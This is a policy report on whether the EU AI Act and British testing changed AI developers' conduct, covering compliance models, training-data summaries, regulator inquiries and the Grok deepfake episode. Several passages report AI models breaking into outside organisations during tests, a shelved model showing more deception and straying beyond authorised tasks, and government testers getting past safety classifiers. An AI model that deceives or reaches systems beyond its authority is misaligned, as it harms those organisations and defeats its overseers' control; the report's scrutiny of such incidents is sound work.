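*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a company that meets every visible requirement but still does too little safety work. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance. It can happen without dishonesty if the regulator can't punish without evidence and the company controls much of that evidence.

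The model works in steps:

1. The provider chooses how open to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Openness includes the documents it supplies and the testing it allows. Buyers will not accept less than a required minimum.
2. The provider also chooses how much safety work to do. Each unit of safety work lowers the probability of harm by the same amount.
3. The customer decides how closely to monitor the product. Monitoring is worth the effort only if the customer can use what it finds, for example by leaving or demanding compensation.
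4. If harm is possible, the provider faces an expected penalty that rises with the evidence available.

The provider never goes beyond the minimum openness, because more would cost money and make it easier to punish. It does as much safety work as the expected penalty justifies:

safety work = (penalty ÷ cost of safety work) × (pressure from documents and monitoring + pressure from independent audits),

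up to the point where no risk remains. Burnat and Davidson illustrate this with a product that has a 60% chance of causing harm if the provider does no safety work. They set the minimum openness at 0.2 and assume that removing all of the risk would be best for society.

| Situation | Reduction in risk from safety work | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Customer finds it hard to switch; no independent audits | 23 points | 37% |
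| Customer can switch more easily; no independent audits | 33 points | 27% |
| Easier switching and strong independent audits | 60 points | 0% |

The second row improves because customers who can switch more easily have more reason to look for faults. The result in the third row is less impressive than it looks because it depends on an assumption in the model that audits are strong enough to produce it.

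In this model, documents controlled by the provider can also improve safety if they contain evidence that could lead to a penalty. Leaving aside the customer's monitoring, the pressure from documents is 1 − exp(−openness). At the minimum openness of 0.2, this lowers the chance of harm by 18 percentage points, to 42%. If the law raises the minimum to 0.4, the chance falls to 27%, and a minimum of about 0.92 would reduce it to zero. So a demanding documentation rule backed by a serious penalty could reduce risk without an auditor.

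But if the penalty is halved, even complete openness removes only about 32 points and leaves the chance of harm at 28%. At that level of penalty, documents cannot reduce the risk further, and any additional pressure has to come from something the provider doesn't control, such as independent audits. Burnat and Davidson also show that compulsory incident reports and liability for actual harm would have a similar effect, if the reports reach the regulator in usable form and the liability is real.

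The AI Act contains both sorts of pressure. Providers of many high-risk systems will check their own compliance, so the assessment of a CV sorter, for example, will depend heavily on documents its maker writes. For general-purpose models, the AI Office can run its own evaluations, which is the better kind of power under the model, if the Office uses it. AISI tests models independently but cannot impose penalties, so its audits add nothing in the formula, which multiplies audits by the penalty.

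This last result is too pessimistic about AISI. The model leaves out two reasons a developer may fix a flaw that AISI finds, which are that it doesn't want the flaw either and that it fears embarrassment. It also leaves out the possibility that an engineer writing a risk assessment finds a problem she would otherwise have missed. But Burnat and Davidson warn that audits can become a formality themselves if the auditor wants to keep its client happy. Their numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet estimated the real ones.

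### Competition

Some companies may want to be more careful but fear that their rivals will not be. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a collective-action problem, in which a developer that slows down for safety takes the loss itself while most of the benefit goes to society at large.

Suppose two developers are about to release competing models. If both do thorough safety work first, each makes a profit of 40. If only one does, it loses customers to its faster rival and makes 15, while the rival makes 55. If neither does, accidents and scandals hurt them both and each makes 30. Whatever the other does, each developer makes 15 more by skipping the safety work. Both therefore skip it and make 30 each, although they would have made 40 each if both had done it.

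A law that imposes an expected penalty of more than 15 for skipping the work changes the best choice for both companies and leaves both richer. The penalty only has to exceed the commercial advantage of skipping the work, which may be far smaller than the harm to the public. Because skipping the work is each company's best choice without the law, a company can sincerely support a rule and still not follow it voluntarily.

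The argument assumes that the law binds every serious competitor to the same standard, and this premise is weak. Under the Code of Practice, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so one can still gain an advantage by accepting more risk than its rivals. If some companies ignore the law and get away with it, things may be worse than with no rule at all, because the law then costs the careful ones money, which was Zerhusen's complaint. Another interviewee, Carsten Kraus, thought the AI Act would be a good regulation if it bound every country, but a disaster for Europe's economy if it applied only there. His fear about the economy is speculative, but he is right that the argument weakens when the rivals are outside Europe. The AI Act covers everyone who sells in the EU, which helps with competition between products there, but it has much less influence on a race between American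 and Chinese laboratories to build the next model.

### One rule for the whole world

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules can become global ones without a treaty. Most multinational companies do not want to lose access to the EU's large, rich market. If the EU's rules are stricter than those elsewhere, a product that meets them can usually be sold anywhere. A company that would rather not make two versions will then follow the EU's rules worldwide, so people in countries such as Britain and Brazil also benefit.

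For AI, the doubtful step is the claim that companies would rather not make two versions, since software is often easy to divide by country. In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and gave no release date (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). This was the second such delay to Apple's AI features, according to Stan (2026) in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. PYMNTS's *Meta’s AI Retreat May Signal EU Regulatory Minefield* reports that Meta had earlier withheld a model that handles several kinds of media, citing an "unpredictable" regulatory environment.

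Apple's dispute is about the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and not the AI Act, so it is not evidence that the AI Act delays products. Apple said the Commission's reading of the Digital Markets Act would force it to give rival assistants direct access to users' data without essential protections. A Commission spokesman replied that nothing in the law stopped Apple from launching, and that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only". The dispute does show that a company may respond to an EU rule by treating Europe separately, even though the European market is large.

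The Brussels effect is more plausible for some AI Act duties than for others. If a developer trains its model to refuse requests for help with a bioweapon, the refusals are part of the model, and training a second version without them would cost money and look bad. Tests before release work similarly, because a developer that finds a flaw while testing for the AI Office also knows about it when releasing the model elsewhere. But a label on a deepfake or a summary for a European regulator is easy to confine to Europe. Hacker and colleagues also quote the German software company SAP, which prefers one EU law to 27 national ones. That is a good reason to have EU-wide rules, but it doesn't show that SAP would follow them outside the EU.

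### Paperwork

Critics often object that the AI Act will replace safety work with paperwork. They argue that unnecessary documents take engineers' time away from testing. Several companies gave examples in the interviews. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with the German banking rules N26 already follows. Jungheinrich, a forklift maker, worried about keeping "20 or 50 required documents" up to date. BMW asked whether a second set of rules would make a braking assistant any safer.

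These companies have an interest in lighter rules, and the German AI Association supported the study, so the examples may overstate the problem. The complaint about duplication is still persuasive, because a bank that already manages a risk gains little from describing it again in another format. But this complaint mostly applies to sectors that already have strict rules. A company selling CV sorters may never have had to write down how it tests for bias, and doing so for the first time could be very useful. Empion told the interviewers that it had always considered documentation part of good engineering.

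The objection is stronger where the document has no standard to meet. Teichmann points out in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act leaves developers, standards bodies and regulators to work out how much bias or loss of privacy is acceptable. Until they do, a provider could describe a badly biased product accurately and thoroughly, and a regulator might struggle to find a fault in the document.

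### Rules that age

Some of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will first apply in August 2028, more than seven years after the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Almost nobody was writing rules for systems like ChatGPT in 2021, and the lawmakers who adopted the Act in 2024 probably did not foresee what systems would be like in 2028.

According to the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, the political scientists Alison Harcourt, Claudio Radaelli and Philipp Trein regard the Act as a "rigidity trap". They argue that the EU took years to negotiate the Act and now finds it easier to remove parts than to adjust them. They prefer the American approach, in which states pass narrower laws once a danger is clear and other states can copy the ones that work. Britain's offences for fake intimate images somewhat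 resemble these narrower laws.

The history of the AI Omnibus partly supports them. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reported that talks on delaying the high-risk rules broke down in spring 2026 over machinery and medical devices. The package that negotiators eventually agreed mostly delayed or eased the rules, but it also banned systems that make fake nudes, about six months after the Commission opened its investigation of Grok. The EU can evidently add a rule quickly when the harm is obvious and almost nobody wants to defend it, but this is harder to do for gradual or technical risks.

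Uuk gives a more favourable history. He works at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that helped shape the Act. The Commission's first draft had no rules for general-purpose models. His institute and others pointed this out in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and lawmakers added the rules before they finished negotiating in December 2023. However, this shows only that the EU can adapt a draft, which is easier than reopening a law that companies have already spent money on. Uuk makes a better argument that the Act's broad duties on systemic risk will still make sense with very different models, and that the Code of Practice can change without new legislation.

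A duty to reduce risk goes out of date slowly because it is vague, but that also makes it harder to enforce. Compliance with a rule requiring a particular test is easy to check, though the test may be useless in two years.

### Costs and delays

Estimates of the cost of compliance are poor. Before the Act was adopted, COCIR, a trade association for makers of medical technology, forecast that the Act would raise compliance costs for AI medical devices by 30–40%, on top of what device law already costs, and that European patients would get the devices three times later than Americans. These forecasts cannot serve as current estimates, because they came from an industry lobby and lawmakers have since changed the text and postponed the device rules. Actual costs will be easier to measure once companies have to comply with the high-risk rules. For now, the interviews suggest that small firms will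 bear a disproportionate share. One founder said that a start-up entering a high-risk area has to hire a regulatory officer on the same day as its chief technology officer.

*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examines whether the prospect of the Act deterred companies, which might already have reduced the number of devices. Using six years of data on AI healthcare products, it compares approvals, patent filings and venture capital investment before and after the EU announced the Act. It finds no sustained, statistically significant change in any source except the OECD's data, where the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed.

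This is useful evidence against an early exodus, but it doesn't show that complying with the Act costs little. The study measured reactions to an announcement, not to rules in force. A result that is not statistically significant may not rule out a moderate effect, and a count of approvals leaves out products whose makers never applied.

OpenEvidence, an AI service that helps doctors find and apply medical research, may be an example of a loss that such a count misses. About 42% of American physicians reportedly use it. It became unavailable in Europe in April 2026. ICT&health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* (2026) attributes this to the AI Act's high-risk obligations, which the company says it cannot realistically meet.

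The AI Act can't be the whole explanation for OpenEvidence's withdrawal. None of the Act's high-risk obligations applied in April 2026, and the company also left the UK, where the Act does not apply. In a notice reproduced in hlrnet's *OpenEvidence*, the company blames "mounting regulatory uncertainty" in both places and mentions the AI Act "among other rules". Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* suggests that British guidance had been moving closer to the EU's approach. It seems fair to count the Act as one cause of the withdrawal, and the uncertainty about its meaning as one of its drawbacks.

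Delay affects safety as well as business. If a tool prevents more errors than it causes, every month without it harms patients, and no incident database will record that harm. Healthcare providers may also be more cautious than the law requires. ICT&health reports that many are putting off AI scribes, which write up notes during appointments, even though the Act might well treat them as low-risk.

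Users may also turn to a less careful supplier. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2 of every 1,000 conversations. A new rule cuts this to 1 but makes the product slower and more expensive, so some users move to an unregulated chatbot that gives dangerous advice in 5 of every 1,000. If 10% of users move, the average rate falls to 1.4, but if 40% move, it rises to 2.6. The rule reduces harm only if fewer than 25% move. Both critics and defenders of the Act therefore need evidence on how many people would switch and how much worse the alternatives are. They could start with what European doctors used after they lost OpenEvidence.

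The law is meant to deter some products. One campaigner told Hacker and colleagues that the bans steer innovation by showing entrepreneurs which kinds of new companies are unwelcome in Europe. The law works as intended if a start-up gives up on reading employees' emotions, but if it gives up on a useful product because its lawyer can't tell which rules apply, the loss brings no obvious benefit.

### What experts expect

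There is so little evidence on outcomes that researchers have turned to expert opinion. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts, about a quarter of those invited, on which of 27 possible measures they believed would work. The three they favoured most were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, third-party audits before a model's release, and risk assessments before release. The AI Act requires incident reports and risk assessments for the most capable models, but it does not require the AI Office to examine every model before release.

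The survey's respondents were told to assume that the law required each measure and that companies carried it out well under competent supervision. Critics of the Act doubt these assumptions. The answers are also opinions from 2024, before the Code of Practice existed.

A later survey reached almost the opposite ranking. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, questioned 24 experts in the United States over three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts rated mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards among the least promising of 11 types of measure. They rated voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising, but were not very optimistic about any measure. The two surveys are compatible because a measure can be effective but unlikely to be adopted. Experts in the second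 survey judged whether measures were desirable and feasible, and they doubted that the US government would adopt strict ones. That doubt does not apply to the EU, which has already passed its law.

In the largest recent survey, Saeri and colleagues questioned 272 experts from many countries in late 2025. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe from each of 24 AI risks by 2030, first if companies and governments carried on as they were, and then if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

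| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

These numbers are alarming, but they include catastrophes that meet only a financial threshold, such as a cyberattack that could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. The experts evidently believe that much of the risk is avoidable. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, but only five with pragmatic efforts. They named governments and regulators, along with the developers of general-purpose models, as the most responsible for reducing the risks.

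But the survey did not ask about the AI Act or any other particular law. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the second scenario short and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. An expert who expects voluntary safety work to halve the risk could have given the same answers as one who expects the AI Office to halve it.

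## Have AI developers changed their conduct because of the law?

AI developers have changed what they disclose. Most leading developers now publish summaries of their training data, which they did not do a year ago. The most likely reason is that enforcement is approaching. It is much harder to tell whether the AI Act has changed how they build and test their models, because they had safety policies before the Act's duties applied and have other reasons to be careful.

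### Summaries of training data

Article 53 of the AI Act requires training-data summaries, which are meant to help people exercise rights they already have. A novelist might want to know whether a company trained its model on her books, and a data protection authority might want to know whether the company used its customers' messages.

The AI Office published a six-page form for summaries of training data in July 2025. Providers must list their public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and AI-generated data, and explain how they handled copyright and illegal material. The duty took effect in August 2025, a year before the Office could enforce it.

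The leading companies did very little in the first few months. OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all signed the Code of Practice, and all released major models between August and December 2025. Yet *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by the think tank Open Future, found only a short passage about training data in each model's documents. GPT-5's, for example, mentioned "information that is publicly available on the internet" but named no websites. Open Future suggested that the companies were buying time until enforcement began, and suspected that they did not want to admit how similar their data was.

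The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has been searching for the summaries of training content that the Act requires. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the lab found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI. Microsoft had published a similar document but had not presented it as the required summary. In late March, the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) still counted four providers, all with small or open-source models.

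The number of public summaries then rose quickly. On 7 August, five days after enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) covered 39. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80.

| Date | Summaries found | Models that seem to need a summary but have none |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4, plus Microsoft's document | Not counted |
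| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Latest count | 80 | 46 |

The growth is less dramatic when measured by the number of providers. The number of summaries has risen twentyfold since January, to 80, while the number of providers has risen sevenfold since March, to 28. Microsoft alone accounts for 20 of the 80 summaries, many of them for small models in its Phi family. A company with many models can add a lot to the total by filling in nearly the same form for each one.

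The share of models with a summary has not risen since August either. It was 66% (39 of 59) then and is 63% (80 of 126) now. These percentages are rough because the lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and it is not always clear when two versions of a model need separate summaries. For example, OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the lab could not find one for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is only a modified version of Luna, OpenAI may not need to publish a second summary.

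### What the grades measure

The Dublin lab also grades the summaries, which matters because a company can publish a form that contains almost no information. Its method works like this:

1. An evaluator checks a summary against up to 242 criteria, such as whether it gives the provider's contact details. Each criterion scores 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not. More important criteria carry more weight.
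2. The evaluator averages the scores within each part of the form. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency score. Accessibility and ease of comprehension count towards a usefulness score, which is meant to reflect whether people could act on the information.
3. The lab averages each score across the eight parts of its assessment and converts the result into a letter grade.

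The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models did best in the January assessment, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 document got 33% and 25%. It scored 87% for the transparency of the document as a whole, which covers matters such as structure, but 0% for disclosure about scraped data.

The lab has now graded 64 summaries:

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
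| A or B | 15 | 11 |
| C | 46 | 26 |
| D or F | 3 | 27 |

Small developers rank highest in the table. Only ten summaries have an A or B for both qualities, and they come from six providers, including the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have no grade above C+. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) concludes that well-funded laboratories should be able to do what small teams have done.

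Large companies have more to lose from describing their training data in detail. Bria AI used only licensed data, so it had little to explain. A detailed description from a company that scraped much of the public web may give evidence to copyright holders who want to sue it.

The missing details are often the ones a copyright holder would need. Many providers say they used Common Crawl, a regularly updated archive of web pages, but not which version, so a newspaper cannot check whether its articles were in it. In August the lab reported that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Some companies did not name the crawlers that collect the pages, and website owners need those names to block them. The lab also objected to phrases such as Microsoft's "may use", which leave it unclear whether the company did anything.

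These grades are not legal findings. The lab counts optional questions as mandatory, so a summary could lose marks without breaking the law. In the January assessment, a second researcher checked the first one's scores instead of grading the summaries independently. Nobody outside a company can compare its summary with the training data, so a neat but false summary could score well.

### Did enforcement make the difference?

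The duty to publish a summary, the form for it and the Code of Practice were all in place by August 2025, but neither OpenAI nor Google published a proper summary that year. The main change in the following months was that the AI Office would soon be able to fine them, which fits the deterrence theory well.

The companies could have been slow for a more innocent reason. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv in January that they were still working to understand the requirements, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. Large companies need time to check what their lawyers will let them publish. But small teams completed the same form, and a deadline helps make a large company finish this kind of work.

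Anthropic also seems to have started publishing summaries because enforcement was approaching, without going back to cover earlier models. The lab has found summaries for Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, but not for the earlier Opus 4.1, 4.5 or 4.6.

A California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 also requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. It may have contributed to the companies' disclosures, but it probably wasn't the main cause. The leading companies still had no EU summaries in March, over two months after the California law took effect, and the documents they later published follow the EU's form.

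Signing the Code does not seem to have mattered much. Meta did not sign, but it has published three summaries, which got a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, the same grades as most of Anthropic's. This suggests that companies published because of the binding duty, whether or not they had signed the Code.

Enforcement probably explains most of the leading companies' change from publishing no summaries to publishing some, but it explains less of the later rise from 39 summaries to 80. Some of the additional summaries cover new models, and the total would rise with each new release even if companies' habits stayed the same. Others may have been online for months before the lab found them, since it found several companies' summaries almost by accident, on pages separate from the models' other documents. Twelve of the 16 summaries not yet graded are from Microsoft, mostly for Phi models,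 and Microsoft's document for Phi-4 was already online in January.

A comparison with Britain cannot settle the matter, because a summary that a company publishes for the EU is available there too.

### Do companies that signed the Code behave better?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, gave 13 developers a score out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models, from training data to how people use them. Companies that signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that did not.

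The signatories averaged 45.0 and the others 33.8, but this 11.2-point gap depends heavily on IBM, a signatory that scored 95. Without IBM, the signatories' average falls to about 37.9 and their lead to about 4 points. The original comparison also counts xAI as a signatory, although it signed only the safety chapter. If xAI, which scored 14, moves to the other group, the lead grows to about 19 points. With so few companies, choices like these change the gap more than any plausible effect of the Code would.

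IBM tops a general transparency ranking but may be neglecting this legal duty. The Dublin lab lists four IBM models as needing an EU summary and has found no summaries for them.

The German benchmark MÖVE (2026) found a much smaller difference: signatories averaged 27.6 and non-signatories 26.3. A gap of 1.3 points would be weak evidence that the Code had an effect, even if the two groups had been identical beforehand.

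Signatories and non-signatories probably differed before the Code existed, since a company that already kept good records could sign with little extra work. If the future signatories already led by 10 points, a lead of 11.2 points afterwards would suggest an effect of only 1.2 points.

Earlier editions of the Transparency Index do not provide the missing baseline, because its criteria and the companies it covers have changed. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the new edition's questions were harder. A better test would be to score the same companies' documents from before and after July 2025 on one fixed set of questions.

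### The AI Office's first questions

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained them, by sending out "simple" requests for information. These are a milder step than a fine or a withdrawal order. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been very cooperative until then. His work let him see this at first hand, but he also has clients to protect.

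The requests covered two subjects, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, including some that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal questions. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of the models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. A company that doesn't answer can receive a second request, and then a fine.

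The copyright questions may have prompted some of the later summaries. On 7 August, the Dublin lab could find a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. It has since found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The order of events is consistent with this explanation, but the names of the 30 companies are not public, so these three may have published for other reasons.

Events over the summer made the safety questions more urgent. In July, OpenAI disclosed that during testing its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts other companies' AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had gained access to three other organisations during its own tests. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, so at least one company has used the Act's reporting system for a serious event.

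The Commission took a harder tone in September, when its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), they had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. Legal power clearly mattered here, since a regulator without it would have had to accept what the companies offered or keep asking.

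In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Both companies had answered by 24 November, but Regnier refused to give the number of incidents, according to a Taiwanese news report (黃, 2026, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*).

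Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open in December or January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. The Commission has not found either company in breach or fined anyone under these rules. Any case will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research and testing, because both companies' models escaped before release.

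The Commission has asked two leading developers what they changed, which is almost exactly the question of this section. It has received their answers, but they are not public. Even the Commission may struggle to check them, because the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. An open letter from campaigners, researchers and two Members of the European Parliament, summarised by Uuk, urges the EU to build the capacity to verify such declarations, including the results of companies' own safety tests.

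### Safety policies before and after the Code

A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The idea came from the companies. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before the EU's Code of Practice appeared, 16 companies promised to write frameworks. The Code is therefore not the reason these documents exist, though it might have improved them.

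The French non-profit SaferAI has produced the most detailed baseline. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could have improved considerably without developing new methods.

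Nearly all the frameworks had the same gaps. Companies generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept, say what level of capability would make them pause development, or search systematically for unknown risks. The Code is relevant to the first gap because it requires signatories to set and justify criteria for acceptable risk. If the next versions of the signatories' frameworks contain clear limits and other companies' do not, that would be decent evidence that the Code has had an effect. The assessor would have to use the same 65 criteria both times.

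The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index offers a rough before-and-after comparison. The institute published one edition in July 2025, a week after the Code, and another in December. Panels of experts graded companies on their overall safety practices, including their frameworks.

| Company | Signed the whole Code? | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ |
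| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C− | C |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | D | D |
| Meta | No | D | D |
| Z.ai | No | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D |

The grades show no sign that signatories improved more than other companies. Two of the three full signatories improved slightly, but the two Chinese companies, which had not signed, improved at least as much. However, the Chinese companies started from a failing grade, where progress is easier. Five months is also a short time for a new code to show results, and the institute changed some of its questions between editions.

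The Code did not stop one signatory from weakening an important promise after signing. Perrigo (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, reported that Anthropic had removed its commitment not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Its new framework promised regular public risk reports instead. Some readers may prefer reports that outsiders can criticise to a promise that the company might not have kept.

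### Other reasons to be careful

California passed a law on the most advanced models in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far below the EU's, but most of the companies have their headquarters in California and cannot easily leave its market. If published frameworks improved in 2026, the Californian law would be at least as plausible a cause as the Code.

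One way to isolate the law's effect is to look for conduct that only EU rules require. The training-data summaries pass this test because they follow the EU's own form. The reports that signatories of the EU's code of practice must send the AI Office before releasing their most capable models would pass too. Published safety frameworks and general improvements in testing do not pass.

Customers also give developers a reason to change their conduct. A bank that lets an AI agent handle payments wants the agent to stay within its instructions, whether or not the law requires it. Such demands for reliability may influence developers more than the vague mentions of compliance that Hacker and colleagues found in tenders.

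OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows how hard it is to separate these motives. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026. In September its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the model showed more deception and had difficulty staying within authorised tasks, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

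This change of conduct is a much bigger sacrifice for the company than filling in a form, and it may have protected people. It also fits the Code's rule against releasing a model whose risk the company finds unacceptable. The news came about five weeks after the AI Office's first requests and less than three weeks after Regnier's warning about recalls.

But OpenAI cited its own standards, not the AI Act, when it shelved the model. It had also just had an embarrassing security breach, and a model that exceeds its instructions would be hard to sell to businesses. Any one of these reasons might have been enough for OpenAI to shelve the model without the Act. If so, the Act had no effect on the decision, even though the decision served the law's aims. Internal records might show whether OpenAI discussed its EU duties. Without them, it would be a mistake to count the decision as a success for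 the AI Act or as proof that voluntary standards are enough.

### What British testing has led developers to fix

AISI's tests provide some of the clearest examples of a government body causing a developer to change a product, although no law required the developer to cooperate. AISI's specialists usually try to get past a model's safeguards, tell the developer how they did it, and test again after the developer makes changes.

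*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how AISI looked for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports. Some led the company to fix its software, others to change how it enforces its policies, and others to retrain its classifiers, the smaller AI programs that detect dangerous requests and answers. To make the testing more realistic, OpenAI gave AISI information and access that ordinary users do not have.

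Anthropic gives a similar account in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). British and American government testers found several ways to defeat the classifiers that protect Claude. Anthropic patched individual weaknesses and in one case redesigned part of the system because the problem was too general for a patch.

The evidence for a causal link is stronger here than in any comparison of signatories with non-signatories, because a tester found a specific fault and the developer then repaired it. But somebody else might have found the same fault soon afterwards. Both companies employ their own testers and pay outsiders to look for weaknesses, so AISI may sometimes have only brought a repair forward by a few weeks. Even that could matter if an attacker was looking for the same weakness.

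These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to publish and had an interest in appearing cooperative. A developer that rejected AISI's advice would have little reason to announce it. The published fixes therefore show that voluntary testing can change a product, but not how often developers leave a fault in place. The AI Office could help to find out how often this happens in the EU, since it has already asked leading developers what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations.

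## Has any AI harm fallen where UK or EU law acted?

No published data show that an AI harm has fallen because of UK or EU law. The closest example is from January 2026, when X restricted its AI tool Grok about ten days after Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, first demanded an explanation. AI-generated sexual images are the best harm to examine, because researchers have counted some of them and the dates of the legal steps are public. For most other harms the AI Act covers, there is no count from before the law to compare with a later one.

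### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025, many X users discovered that they could ask the Grok account to remove the clothes from a photograph of someone. Grok then posted the altered picture publicly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes users doing this to children as well as adults. According to internal documents cited in the paper, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

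The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of those showed women.

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which put the total at about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 of children. Its researchers classified a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had made on X, then scaled up the result.

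The figure for children is therefore based on about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 18,000 and 28,000, so Vergnolle's "at least" 23,000 is too firm. Sampling error matters much less for the 3 million, but that figure includes adults in swimwear, and the researchers did not check whether the people shown had consented. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, describes all 3 million as non-consensual, which the sample cannot establish. Neither figure is a count of victims, since one woman may appear in dozens of images.

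The legal and commercial pressure on X built up within days.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 January | India's government orders X to deal with the images |
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X and gives it until 9 January to explain itself |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 9 January | X answers Ofcom and limits the Grok account's image tools to paying users; three US senators ask Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores |
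| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14–15 January | California opens an investigation; X says it has stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people |
| 26 January | The Commission opens a formal investigation |
| 3 February | The UK's Information Commissioner opens an investigation |
| 6 February | Creating such an image of an adult, or asking for one, becomes an offence in England and Wales |

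### What made X change Grok?

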